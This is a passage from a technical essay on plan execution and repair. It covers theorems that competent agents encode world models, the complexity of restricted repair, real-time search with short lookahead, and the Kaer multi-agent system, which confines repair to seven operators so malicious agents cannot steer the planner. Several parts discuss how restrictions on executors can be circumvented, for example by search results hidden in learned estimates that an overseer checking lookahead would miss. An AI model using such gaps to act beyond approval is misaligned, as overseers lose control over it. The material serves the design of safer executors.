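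For *k* = 6, green wins with probability 0.35 and red with probability 0.65, so the best robot flashes red. For *k* = 7, green wins with probability 0.62, so the best robot flashes green. Someone who can't see the door but watches the light while raising *k* one step at a time sees it change from red to green at 7. Dividing 7 by the number of pushes gives 0.7, the probability that the door opens.

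A less competent robot may change at a slightly different point. With *δ* = 0.1, it still has to change at 7, because choosing the wrong color at 6 or 7 would lower its chance of success too much. With *δ* = 0.5, it may change at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate can range from 0.6 to 0.8. More pushes narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result yields the whole table.

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since the light counts as one subgoal and each push as two (getting to the door and pushing it, then the result). In terms of depth, Theorem 1 limits the error of each estimate as follows:

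error ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The table gives this limit for three cases.

| Goal depth *n* | *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 | *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.9 | *P* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | more than 1 | 0.15 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.007 |

At depth 2, the limit on the error is uninformative, because always guessing 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must encode a fairly accurate model at depth 501. When *δ* is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as *δ*/√*n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*.

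If every action has one certain result, as in the STRIPS warehouse, *P* is always 0 or 1 and the limit is zero. A single attempt is enough, because an agent that bets on an impossible result fails every time, and no failure rate below 1 allows that.

Choosing between repairs, such as whether to keep pushing or take the detour through D, is similar to the problem of opening a door more than seven times out of ten, though nobody would give a warehouse robot a goal like that. Richens and colleagues also note that the proof uses only a small set of *n* simple either-or goals for each transition, and that other sets would probably work too. A designer who trained an executor on a modest list of simple tasks might therefore give it enough knowledge, in principle, for any task in the same world. The theorem does not apply to Blockhead because Blockhead accepts only one kind of goal, copying a given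 stack.

### Goals that end after one step

Theorem 1 has no useful content for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate result for them. Their Theorem 2 shows that if an agent is optimal at every goal of the form "be in one of these states immediately after your next action", an observer cannot use its choices to narrow down any transition probability at all.

Suppose the robot wants the door open after its next action and chooses to push rather than wait. The observer learns only that pushing is at least as likely to work as waiting. The two might be equally likely to work, with any chance of success from 0 to 1, because any choice is optimal when all actions have the same effects. This holds even if the observer knows the robot's choice for every state and every immediate goal. An agent that pursues only immediate goals therefore needs to know which action is best,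 but not how likely that action is to succeed.

Theorem 2 restricts an agent's goals, not how far ahead the agent looks, so the theorem does not cover an executor that looks only one step ahead while working toward a distant goal.

The result also shows what was missing from the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem proves much less than its usual summary, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible responds to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed response as a model, but it could be the same action in every state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this weakness to short horizons, since a constant response can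 be enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires several coordinated steps.

### Agents that fail at some goals

Real agents rarely have the same failure rate across all goals. A robot may be excellent at some tasks of a given depth and always fail at others, in which case *δ* is 1 and Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and tried to recover the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the betting procedure.

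The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. For the most experienced agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it further to 600 only cut the error to 0.031. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own knowledge, since deeper goals cannot reveal more than an agent has learned.

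These agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one and performs unevenly. It is not evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one.

Nayebi has since proved that a low *average* failure rate is enough. If an agent does well on average over bets about randomly chosen transitions, the average error of the recovered model is small, even if the agent sometimes randomizes. The condition still concerns the goals on which the agent is tested, and Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

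Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and argue against assuming uniform competence. They consider suboptimal agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, such an agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They replace the general guarantee with one for single transitions. If an agent bets well on a transition, its choices encode that transition accurately, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. In their example of an agent that shops online, success often depends on a few steps, such as logging in or submitting the order, and errors elsewhere may do no harm. An executor may likewise need accurate knowledge of doors and keys but not of sprinklers.

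### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the original assumptions, one of which was that the agent never randomizes. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its light would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, yet nothing about the door could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The probabilities can then still be estimated from a randomizing agent's choices, though less precisely. For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and depth 51, the error bound rises from about 0.11 to about 0.19.

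The other assumption was that the agent sees the true state. Cifuentes proved that the result holds without it, even in a world where all states look the same. As Cifuentes explains, this is less impressive than it sounds. Once the robot has chosen its light, it can move at random, because with no deadline it will eventually reach the door as many times as necessary. It only has to get that first choice right. The goals also refer to true states rather than to what the robot observes, so it can achieve one without noticing.

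Changing either feature could break the result. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks alike would not need the probabilities. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Nayebi treats hidden states differently and proves a weaker result. Because different underlying worlds can look identical to the agent, its competence does not reveal the true transition probabilities, but it does require a memory that can distinguish past events that call for different bets. Executors usually have deadlines and judge success by what they can observe, so Nayebi's result seems to fit them better.

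Cifuentes also found that simpler goals suffice. In the original procedure, the two sides of a bet on ten pushes together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of results. Cifuentes uses bets between only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. With the sticking door, the best robot would bet on three successes in a row (probability 0.343) rather than one failure (0.3), but on one failure rather than four successes in a row (0.240). These two choices place *P* between about 0.68 and 0.72. With such goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*. An agent can therefore be considerably less general than Richens and colleagues assumed and still encode a model of its world.

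### One goal in a changing world

All these results concern agents that accept many different goals in a world whose rules stay the same. An executor that carries out a new plan every hour for a different customer is somewhat like such an agent. But the warehouse robot has one approved goal, to get the box to C, and its task is difficult because the warehouse keeps changing.

Pursuing a single goal in an unchanging world requires much less knowledge. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for one fixed goal contains *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the world, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions. For a warehouse with 2,048 states and five actions, that is about 4,800 bits, while a full list of which state follows each action in each state would take about 113,000.

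It may require even less if the robot has unlimited time. A robot that cannot get stuck, as in the reversible domains of Jonsson and colleagues, will eventually deliver the box by moving at random. So the goal "box in C, eventually" does not by itself require a world model.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied a case more like the robot's, in which the agent has one fixed objective and must keep serving it after its environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, the probabilities of its values given its direct causes. A change, which they call a shift, is an outside intervention on a variable, such as forcing it to take a certain value. The agent learns what the change is and must then choose well without retraining.

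Suppose the robot must choose between the door and the detour. The door scores 1 if it opens and 0 if it sticks, while the detour always scores 0.6. The door opens 80% of the time, but a colleague jams it with probability *q* and tells the robot the value of *q*. The door is the better choice when 0.8 × (1 − *q*) is more than 0.6, which means when *q* is below 25%. An observer who knows the scores and sees the robot switch at 25% can calculate that the door normally opens 0.6/0.75 = 80% of the time.

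The observer can then ask about causes further back. If the colleague makes the air damp and the robot now switches at 14%, the door must open about 70% of the time in damp air. The robot's choice reveals what it knows about how damp affects the door, although it never had to make a decision about the weather. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the general idea that the agent must know how the direct causes of its score affect the score, then how their causes affect them, and so on back through the network.

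Richens and Everitt proved that an observer can recover the full network of causes behind an agent's score if the agent responds optimally to all such changes, including random mixtures of them. If the agent scores slightly below the optimum, the observer gets an approximate network, which may miss weak causal links. The network's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall while the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct network is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes.

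This is the closest thing to a proof of step 2, but it has two conditions. It holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced cases such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average. It also requires that at least one possible change alter the best decision. An executor that keeps repairing its plan would normally meet both conditions.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This suits a doctor who estimates a patient's risk, but not an executor such as a robot that unlocks doors. Richens and Everitt made the assumption mainly to simplify their proofs and expected that they could drop it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) then proved a version for agents whose actions change their surroundings. Their example is an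 industrial robot that moves around and uses tools.

The result also applies when an executor has to discover what went wrong, as it often does, instead of being told about each change. An agent that can handle unannounced changes can also handle announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it needs at least as much knowledge as handling announced changes requires.

The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with changes to *every* variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes needs only part of the network. So the range of failures an executor must handle determines how much it has to model (step 2), and the theorem doesn't apply to an executor built for a short list of failures. Even a universal executor only has to know about things that affect its goal.

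Within those bounds, an executor may need more knowledge than an agent that pursues many goals in a stable world. Richens and colleagues show this by comparing their result with the earlier one. If a warning light is on whenever a door is locked, a table of transition probabilities records that the two go together after every action, but not whether the lock controls the light or the light controls the lock. A robot that plans from a fixed description of the warehouse can plan well without knowing which, and might never need to know as long as nothing interferes. But if someone unscrews the bulb while the robot is executing its plan, it has to know whether the door is now unlocked.

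### Rare and irreversible failures

The 2025 theorem provides the weakest guarantees for rare events, and rare events are often what make plans fail. Suppose a shelf collapses in 1% of the cases where the robot puts a box on it. For *δ* = 0.1 and depth 51, the limit on the error is 0.02, twice the probability of a collapse. An agent could treat the collapse as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. To bring the limit down to a tenth of the true probability, the agent would need to be competent at goals of depth about 22,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited depth need only learn the more common transitions.

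The theorem doesn't cover irreversible failures, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Nayebi explains that this assumption ensures that the agent can carry out the test goals from any starting point. A robot can push a door ten times but smash a particular vase only once, so no one can offer it a bet on how often the vase breaks in ten falls. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a competent executor to know which of its actions it cannot undo, though for safety this may be the most important thing for it to know.

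The 2024 theorem handles this case better because it concerns a single decision, so the agent never has to return to where it started. An observer can learn about the vase from how fragile it has to be before the robot stops carrying it. But the theorem still requires the agent to respond well to changes in the vase's fragility. If an executor is tested only on mishaps it can undo, neither theorem provides evidence about the mishaps it can't undo.

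### Having a model and using it

These proofs show that an agent's choices contain certain information, but not that the agent uses it to predict anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A robot could use a stored list to look up which light to flash for each value of *k*. The list contains the number 0.7 in the sense that an observer can calculate it from the entries, but no part of the robot needs to do the calculation.

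Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that some writers regard any policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Zhu distinguishes a policy, which selects actions, from a model, which predicts their effects. The same knowledge can be used to plan during a task or built into a policy that acts directly.

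An executor could therefore satisfy step 2 without satisfying step 3. It would have learned the information in a world model during training, and would respond to each failure without comparing alternatives. Such an executor would face the obstacle that Jonsson and colleagues identified for universal plans, which in general cannot be small, fast and complete at once.

Even if the executor never plans with its model, someone else might. The betting procedure extracts an explicit table of transition probabilities from a sufficiently general agent, and an ordinary search program can use that table to plan for any goal. Nebel and Koehler turned a repairer into a planner in a similar way. Richens and colleagues think this could help with safety, because overseers could extract a model from a system that understands its surroundings better than they do and use the model to check plans. Anyone else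 who can query the executor could also extract its model.

The procedure works only if the executor accepts the test goals, so an outsider could not run it on an executor that accepts only approved plans. But that executor must still contain the knowledge if it is as competent as the theorem requires. It might also learn to search with that knowledge itself, and researchers have found signs of planning inside some trained networks.

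## Proofs about executors with few repair actions or short lookahead

A designer who accepts that an executor will sometimes fail can try to keep it from becoming a second planner by allowing it only a few repair actions or by limiting how far it looks ahead. Researchers have proved results about both restrictions. A small set of repair actions keeps the search small, as long as the executor cannot insert them at arbitrary points in the old plan. An executor with short lookahead can still reach a distant goal one step at a time if it remembers what it has tried.

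### Difficulty that depends on a small number

Nebel and Koehler measured the difficulty of repair against the size of the whole planning problem. Parameterized complexity theory adds a second number, the parameter, which is small in the cases of interest. For an executor, the parameter could be the number of repair actions it may use. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method always solves it in time at most proportional to

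*f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*

Here *n* is the size of the problem, *k* is the parameter, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *k*. The function *f* may grow so quickly that the method is useless when *k* is large, but when *k* is small the method can handle very large problems. A method that takes *n*^*k* steps is much worse. For *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, 2^*k* × *n* is about a million, while *n*^*k* is 10³⁰.

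Some problems seem to have no method of the good kind. Complexity theorists sort them into classes, from W[1] and W[2] up to W[P] and para-PSPACE. A typical W[2]-complete problem is to choose *k* people so that every group on a list includes at least one of them. Theorists believe that each class is larger than the one before it, but no one has proved this.

### Joining an old plan to a new situation

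De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, studied a repairer that adds steps before and after an old plan, using only actions from a given set. It must return the world to the state in which the old plan was meant to start. The same results hold if the repairer may drop actions from the beginning and end of the old plan. An executor halfway through a plan is in this position, since it only needs to rejoin the part it has not yet carried out.

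In the warehouse, the robot would have to get from "in B with the box, door locked" to "in B with the box, door unlocked". Under the strict version of this requirement, the trip to the office would not count as a repair, because it leaves the key in the lock and the plan assumed that the key was in the office. De Haan and colleagues also proved their results for a looser version, in which the remaining actions only have to be possible. A cautious designer might still prefer the strict version, since it rules out repairs that leave something else changed.

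The proofs use variables that can have more than two values, so one variable for the robot's position replaces four separate facts. The table shows the results when the parameter limits one or two features of the added steps.

| What the limit covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of different repair actions | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Variables and values that repairs mention | Fixed-parameter tractable |
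| Number of added steps, and variables | W[1]-complete |
| Number of added steps | W[2]-complete |
| Number of added steps, and values | W[2]-complete |
| Variables only | W[*t*]-hard for every *t* |
| Values only | para-PSPACE-complete |

Limiting the number of different actions works because their order has only a limited effect on the final state. An action in this notation sets its variables to fixed values, whatever they were before, so it cannot, for instance, add one to a counter. If two actions set the same variable, the later one determines its value. The final state therefore depends only on which repair actions took effect and on the order in which each *last* took effect.

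With seven actions, there is one way to use none of them, 7 ways to use one, and 42 ways to use two in some order. Using three, four, five, six or seven of them gives 210, 840, 2,520, 5,040 and 5,040 ways. The total is 13,700, so the executor's repairs can reach at most that many states, even if the warehouse has trillions of states and the executor may take any number of steps. The limit rises to about 9.9 million states for ten actions and 6.6 quintillion for twenty.

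These must be fully specified actions, such as "drive from A to B". An executor that may only drive, lift and unlock can still have many of them. In a warehouse with 100 rooms, "drive" alone could stand for 9,900 actions. De Haan and colleagues point out that planning systems usually have many actions because they combine a few types of action with many objects. They suggest that repair after a failure during execution is tractable when few actions are available, for example because resources are limited.

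Limiting an executor to a few actions does not keep its repairs short or harmless. The trip to the office uses eight different actions, and an executor allowed exactly those eight could make the whole trip. The general limit for eight actions is 109,601 states, but the robot can reach only 15 because most orders of these actions are impossible. Someone could check in advance whether each of the 15 is acceptable.

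Limiting the number of both variables and values works similarly, because only a limited number of different actions can be defined over them. In STRIPS, limiting the number of facts that repairs may involve is enough. Limiting only the number of values doesn't help, because each variable in ordinary STRIPS planning already has just two.

### Why a limit on steps is expensive

De Haan and colleagues note that a repair that needs few added steps can still be hard to find. If the executor can choose from 50 actions at each of four steps, there are 50⁴ = 6.25 million possible sequences. A computer that tests a million sequences per second would take about six seconds to test them all. With eight steps, as in the trip to the office, there are 39 trillion sequences, and testing them would take about 15 months.

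A fixed limit on steps therefore bounds the work. With a limit of four steps, the number of sequences grows as the fourth power of the number of actions, which is polynomial. But each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of actions, and W[2]-completeness is strong evidence that no method avoids this kind of growth in general. One exception is when no two repair actions set the same variable to the same value. The executor then never has to choose between two ways of setting a variable to a given value, and limiting the number of steps is enough to avoid this growth.

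### One repair action that is still hard to use

None of these limits helps in a more general setting, where the executor reuses only the old sequence of actions, may insert steps anywhere in it, and does not have to return to any expected state. De Haan and colleagues proved that this problem is W[P]-complete even with limits on actions, steps, variables and values all at once.

The proof uses a single repair action, which in effect turns on a switch. Suppose the old plan turns the switch off before trying to open each valve. A valve opens only while the switch is on, so the plan as written opens none. The plan's last actions combine the states of the valves, like the gates of an electronic circuit, and the plan succeeds only if the right valves are open.

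The executor can open any valve by turning the switch on just before the plan reaches that valve. With 200 valves and four uses of the switch, it can choose four valves in about 65 million ways. Finding the right ones is as hard as finding inputs that make an arbitrary circuit output "yes". The problem is this hard even with only one repair action because the old plan supplies everything else.

The proof assumes that an impossible action has no effect and the plan continues. The simple executor Run-Plan would instead stop at the first closed valve and report failure. Stopping rules out the construction, but it does not prove that the limits then work. The designer has more reason to rely on the limits if the executor can add steps only at the point of failure and must make the remaining actions possible before it resumes.

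### Reaching a distant goal one step at a time

Limiting lookahead would matter most if an executor that looked one step ahead could achieve only what lies one step away. Korf, in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, described an algorithm for which this is false. Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*, stores an estimate *h*(*s*) of how much it will cost to reach the goal from each state *s*. In its simplest form, it considers every action *a* that is possible now, adds the cost of the action to the estimate for the state that would follow, and stores the lowest total as the new estimate for the current state:

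*h*(*s*) ← minimum over *a* of [cost(*s*, *a*) + *h*(γ(*s*, *a*))]

It then performs the action with the lowest total and repeats the procedure.

Suppose six rooms lie in two rows, with rooms 1, 2 and 3 directly above rooms 6, 5 and 4. Doors connect only rooms with consecutive numbers. A robot in room 1 has to reach room 6, on the other side of a wall. Its initial estimates of the number of moves to room 6 assume that all neighboring rooms have doors between them, so they are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for rooms 1 to 6.

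A robot that never changed these estimates would go back and forth between rooms 1 and 2 forever, because room 1 looks so close to the goal. With LRTA*, the robot gets out:

| Move | Current room | Totals for neighboring rooms | New estimate | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Room 2: 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Room 1: 4; room 3: 4 | 4 | 1 (a tie) |
| 3 | 1 | Room 2: 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Room 1: 6; room 3: 4 | 4 | 3 |
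| 5 | 3 | Room 2: 5; room 4: 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | Room 3: 4; room 5: 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | Room 4: 3; room 6: 1 | 1 | 6 |

The robot needs seven moves, two more than the shortest route, and never looks beyond the next room.

Korf showed that this kind of search always succeeds if there are finitely many states, every action has a positive cost, the initial estimates are finite, and the goal is reachable from every state. To prove this, he considered a robot that circles forever among some set of states. Each time the robot leaves the state with the lowest estimate in the set, that state's estimate rises, because the next state's estimate is at least as high and the move adds a positive cost. Eventually every estimate in the set is so high that the robot chooses a move out of it.

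The locked-door problem meets these conditions, since the robot can always go back for the key. If it keeps a separate estimate for each combination of robot, box, key and door states, it will eventually fetch the key and deliver the box, even with one-step lookahead.

Looking further ahead mostly saves moves. Korf tested RTA*, a closely related algorithm, on sliding-tile puzzles. Looking ten moves ahead, it solved the eight-tile puzzle in 42 moves on average, twice the optimal 21. Looking 22 moves ahead, it solved the 15-tile puzzle in 106 moves, also twice the optimal 53.

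More lookahead can even make things worse. In *Learning, Commitment, and Completeness in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Thomas and Ruml (2026) found that LRTA* as originally described can run forever when it looks two steps ahead. Their example includes six squares in a row whose estimated distances to the goal are 5, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 5, and the goal lies beyond both ends. From the fourth square, the agent adds the steps to each square two steps away to that square's estimate, which gives 2 + 1 = 3 for the second square and 2 + 5 = 7 for the sixth. The fourth square's estimate therefore stays at 3, and the agent moves to the third square. There it faces the mirror image of this choice and moves back.

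This can happen only when the agent looks more than one step ahead and the estimates for neighboring states are inconsistent, as 5 and 1 are for squares one move apart. Thomas and Ruml fixed the algorithm by using the highest total along each path instead of the total at its end. The path to the left then has a total of 4, because the third square gives 1 + 3, so the estimate rises and the agent eventually escapes.

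Short lookahead is a handicap when actions are irreversible. LRTA* learns by acting, so a robot that looks only one step ahead may go through a door that locks behind it. The algorithm's guarantee does not cover such worlds. Even without dead ends, an agent may revisit the same states for a long time before its estimates are high enough to make it leave. Short lookahead therefore limits an executor much more when it has little time or can easily break things than when it has plenty of time and can undo its mistakes. But a shortsighted executor is not safe if the first irreversible mistake is the harm that its overseers fear.

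### Value estimates as stored planning

After its first trip through the six rooms, the robot has estimates of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for rooms 1 to 5, which are the true distances to room 6. On a second trip it goes straight there. It still looks only one step ahead, but it makes the same choices as a planner that has searched the entire route.

If *h*(*s*) is the exact cost of reaching the goal from every state, the action with the lowest sum of its own cost and the next state's *h* is the first step of a cheapest plan. The estimates already contain the result of a long search. Korf proved that LRTA* learns these exact costs over repeated trials, at least along every optimal path from the starting states it encounters, if the initial estimates never exceed the true costs and the algorithm breaks ties at random. A planner could also compute the estimates in advance, or a network could learn them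 in training. An overseer who checked only how many steps an executor compares would not detect the search results stored in its estimates.

Exact estimates for every state amount to a universal plan, so the theorem of Jonsson and colleagues applies to them too, and they cannot in general be both small and quick to compute. They can be very compact in domains with a simple structure. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) gives the example of a robot that carries balls from one room to another. Its rules need only three yes-or-no features: whether the robot is in the first room, whether any balls are left there, and whether it is holding one. These features have only eight combinations, but the same rules work for a thousand balls, which take thousands of actions to move.

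### Subgoals from the planner

The reply about lookahead is stronger if the planner, as well as listing actions, divides a long task into subgoals, each easy to reach from the one before. For the locked door, the subgoals could be to have the box on the floor of B, be in the office, hold the key, be back in B, have the door unlocked, hold the box, and have the box in C. Each takes one or two actions, so an executor that looked two steps ahead could carry out the ten-action plan without estimates or memory of past attempts. Anyone who approved the subgoals would also know about the key.

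Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, introduced a measure of how easy a subgoal is. A problem has width 1 if a chain of single facts leads from the current state to the goal, and every shortest plan for one fact can be extended by one action into a shortest plan for the next. For width 2, the chain can include pairs of facts, and so on.

Their search method, IW, exploits low width. IW(1) explores states in order of distance from the current state and keeps only those that make some fact true for the first time in the search. IW(2) also keeps states that make a pair of facts true together for the first time. With 100 facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but IW(1) expands at most 100 and IW(2) at most 10,000. IW(*w*) always finds a shortest plan for a problem of width *w*.

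Lipovetzky and Geffner split benchmark problems into 37,921 problems with one goal fact each. Averaged over the domains, IW(1) solved 37% of them and IW(2) solved another 51%. Fewer than 12% required a higher setting, mostly in a few domains, such as one about mixing cocktails. IW solved 34,627 of the problems within the time and memory limits, while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762.

The original problems, which have several goals at once, are harder. Bonet and Geffner proved that delivering one package has width 2 however large the map is, but delivering any number of packages has no fixed width, because a chain of small sets of facts cannot record all the packages already delivered. If the subgoal is always to deliver one more package, each search is small again. More generally, they proved that a planner can solve a whole problem in polynomial time when the problem is divided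 into subgoals of bounded width. A complete set of rules for choosing actions, like those for the balls, is the extreme case, in which every subgoal is one step away.

Low-width problems take little compute to search, but their plans can be long. Uncovering a block beneath 50 others has width 1 and takes 99 actions. An executor limited to IW(1) would find that plan easily, so a designer who wants to restrict lookahead has to limit it separately. The executor also still needs to predict the effects of its actions.

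The planner also has to find suitable subgoals. Lipovetzky and Geffner tried achieving goals one at a time, in whatever order the search reached them. This solved 819 of 1,150 benchmark problems, slightly more than the 789 solved by a standard planner with cost estimates, but it can lead to states from which the remaining goals are unreachable. Checking subgoals in advance is also hard. In *Computing Planning Width*, Song, Umboh and colleagues proved that deciding whether a problem has width at most *k* is PSPACE-complete if *k* is part of the input. For a fixed *k* it is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. The planner can still test a particular subgoal by running IW on it. Planning remains difficult, but most of the difficulty now falls on the planner, as the designer intended.

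### An executor with an adjustable horizon

Barrett (2004), in *From Hybrid Systems to Universal Plans via Domain Compilation*, built a system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which the planner sends the executor subgoals instead of actions. The executor uses a stored structure called a "universal(*n*) plan" to find the best way to reach them from the current state in at most *n* rounds of actions. If there is no way to do so, the executor signals failure and the planner has to change the plan. When *n* is large enough to cover the whole domain, the executor can reach any attainable goal from any state.

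To make such a structure, a compiler writes the rules of the domain for *n* rounds as a logical formula, then rearranges it so that parts joined by "and" have no variables in common. The executor can then find the best plan in one pass through the formula, adding costs at each "and" and taking the lowest at each "or". In a domain with three toy blocks and 18 actions, the structure grew from 478 nodes for one round to 3,976 for four, compared with 104,976 possible sequences of four actions. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the structure grew linearly with *n* but exponentially with the number of disks.

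In the warehouse, *n* would determine whether the planner or the executor deals with the locked door. Suppose the subgoal is for the robot to be in C with the box. With *n* = 2, the executor signals failure and the planner must send new subgoals, which people can read. With *n* = 9, the executor finds the trip to the office by itself and signals no failure. Limiting lookahead therefore also limits how much the executor does without approval, provided that it cannot set its own subgoals. The limit does not reduce the knowledge the executor needs, because a universal(*n*) plan contains the rules for every action in the domain.

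### Restrictions that depend on one another

Suppose an executor may add up to four steps per repair and may begin another repair when the first falls short. Two repairs are long enough for the trip to the office. After the first four steps, the robot is in the office with the key in its gripper, further from C than when it started and without the box. Short lookahead gives it no reason to go there, but a learned estimate that rates holding the key highly does. A memory of what has failed also does, but more slowly. With unlimited attempts, random moves can be enough, as they are for the executor that Jonsson and colleagues described for reversible domains.

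Short lookahead therefore limits what an executor can achieve only when combined with other restrictions. The designer has to limit the total number of steps added over the whole task, not just in each repair. The executor must not carry estimates over from one attempt to the next or start with estimates computed or trained for distant goals. Excluding trained estimates may be the hardest part, since a neural network could contain them without anyone intending it.

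A small set of fully specified repair actions limits an executor's search with less need for other restrictions. With seven such actions, the executor can reach at most 13,700 states from the point of failure, regardless of what it remembers or how long it keeps trying. The search for the whole task stays small only if the executor also cannot insert these actions throughout the old plan, and someone has to check what the actions can do in combination. The executor needs to predict the effects of only its seven actions and those left in the plan, which weakens step 2 of the argument as well as step 3. How many failures it could fix is an empirical question that existing systems with fixed repair operators help to answer.

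## Experiments with fixed sets of repairs

Researchers have begun to use language-model agents to measure how many real failures a system can fix with a small set of repairs. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed experiments, which compared a system built to change its plans in only seven ways with one that can change them freely.

### How Kaer repairs a plan

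Kaer is a system in which several language-model agents with different tools share a task. One agent browses the web, for instance, while another reads files and a third writes code. A planner, also a language model, divides the task into subtasks and assigns each to one agent. Each subtask has an instruction in ordinary language, a list of capabilities the agent may use, and the results it needs from earlier subtasks. A component called the orchestrator starts the subtasks in order and passes the results along.

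In many such systems, the planner reads what the agents write and revises the plan, so a malicious agent can influence the plan. Mallick and colleagues designed Kaer to prevent this. An agent that fails can only choose from a fixed list of failure reports, such as "input artifact absent", "endpoint access denied" or "information not found". The planner sees the report but nothing the agent wrote. The list has 13 reports, each with suggested repairs, and includes one that the system itself issues when an agent never answers.

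The planner then writes a repair, which is a sequence of one or more of these operators:

| Operator | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again, unchanged |
| Revise-directive | Gives a subtask a new instruction |
| Rescope | Changes the capabilities that a subtask may use |
| Reassign | Gives a subtask to another agent |
| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
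| Rewire | Changes which earlier results a subtask receives |

The operators can change only the failed subtask and those after it. The orchestrator applies them to a copy of the plan and accepts the new plan only if it meets four conditions:

- Every agent offers the capabilities that its subtask uses.
- The user has allowed those capabilities for this task.
- Each agent's results go only to agents on an approved list.
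- Every subtask except the last produces a result that a later subtask uses.

If a repair needs a capability that the user has not allowed, the orchestrator asks the user. A repair budget limits how many failures in a task the planner may try to repair. Once the budget runs out, the next failure ends the task without a result.

The agents that carry out the plan can work flexibly within their own subtasks, but when a subtask fails they only report the failure, much as Run-Plan does. The planner makes every repair, using the same language model that wrote the original plan. So the experiment, like Saetti and Scala's, does not test how little ability a repairer needs.

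### One failed subtask

One test task asks for an average calculated from a script's output. The output uses codes, and the list that matches codes to names is on a web page. Suppose the plan's only subtask tells the coding agent to run the script and calculate the average.

1. The coding agent runs the script, finds that it needs a list it does not have, and reports "input artifact absent".
2. The orchestrator counts the failure against the repair budget and passes the report to the planner. The suggestions are to connect the subtask to an earlier one that produces the missing item, to add a subtask that obtains it, or to change the instruction.
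3. There is no earlier subtask, so the planner uses Insert to add one in which the web agent looks for the list. The coding subtask moves to second place. The planner then uses Rewire to pass the list to the coding agent.
4. The orchestrator checks the new plan. Without Rewire, it would reject the plan because no later subtask would use the list. If the user had not allowed web browsing, it would ask for permission.
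5. The new plan replaces the old one, and the web agent starts work.

The coding agent cannot tell the planner where the list is, even if the script prints the web address. The planner has to work out from the task and the available agents that the web is a good place to look.

### What narrow repair cost

Existing benchmarks did not require replanning, so Mallick and colleagues created one called Cintra. It has 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the request does not mention. In five tasks, an agent or tool fails or has limits. In another five, the necessary agents, steps or order only become clear along the way. In the remaining four, the location or form of the data only becomes clear along the way.

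They ran each task five times with harmless agents, which gave 70 benign trials for each system and language model. They also paired the tasks with attackers' objectives in 164 combinations and ran each combination five times with one malicious agent, which gave 820 attack trials.

The unrestricted system was Magentic-One. Its orchestrator reads every agent's reply, chooses the next agent, writes that agent's instruction, and makes a new plan when progress stalls. Nothing checks these choices. The table compares the systems running on the language model gpt-5.6-sol.

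| | Kaer | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed: failing agents or tools | 92% | 96% |
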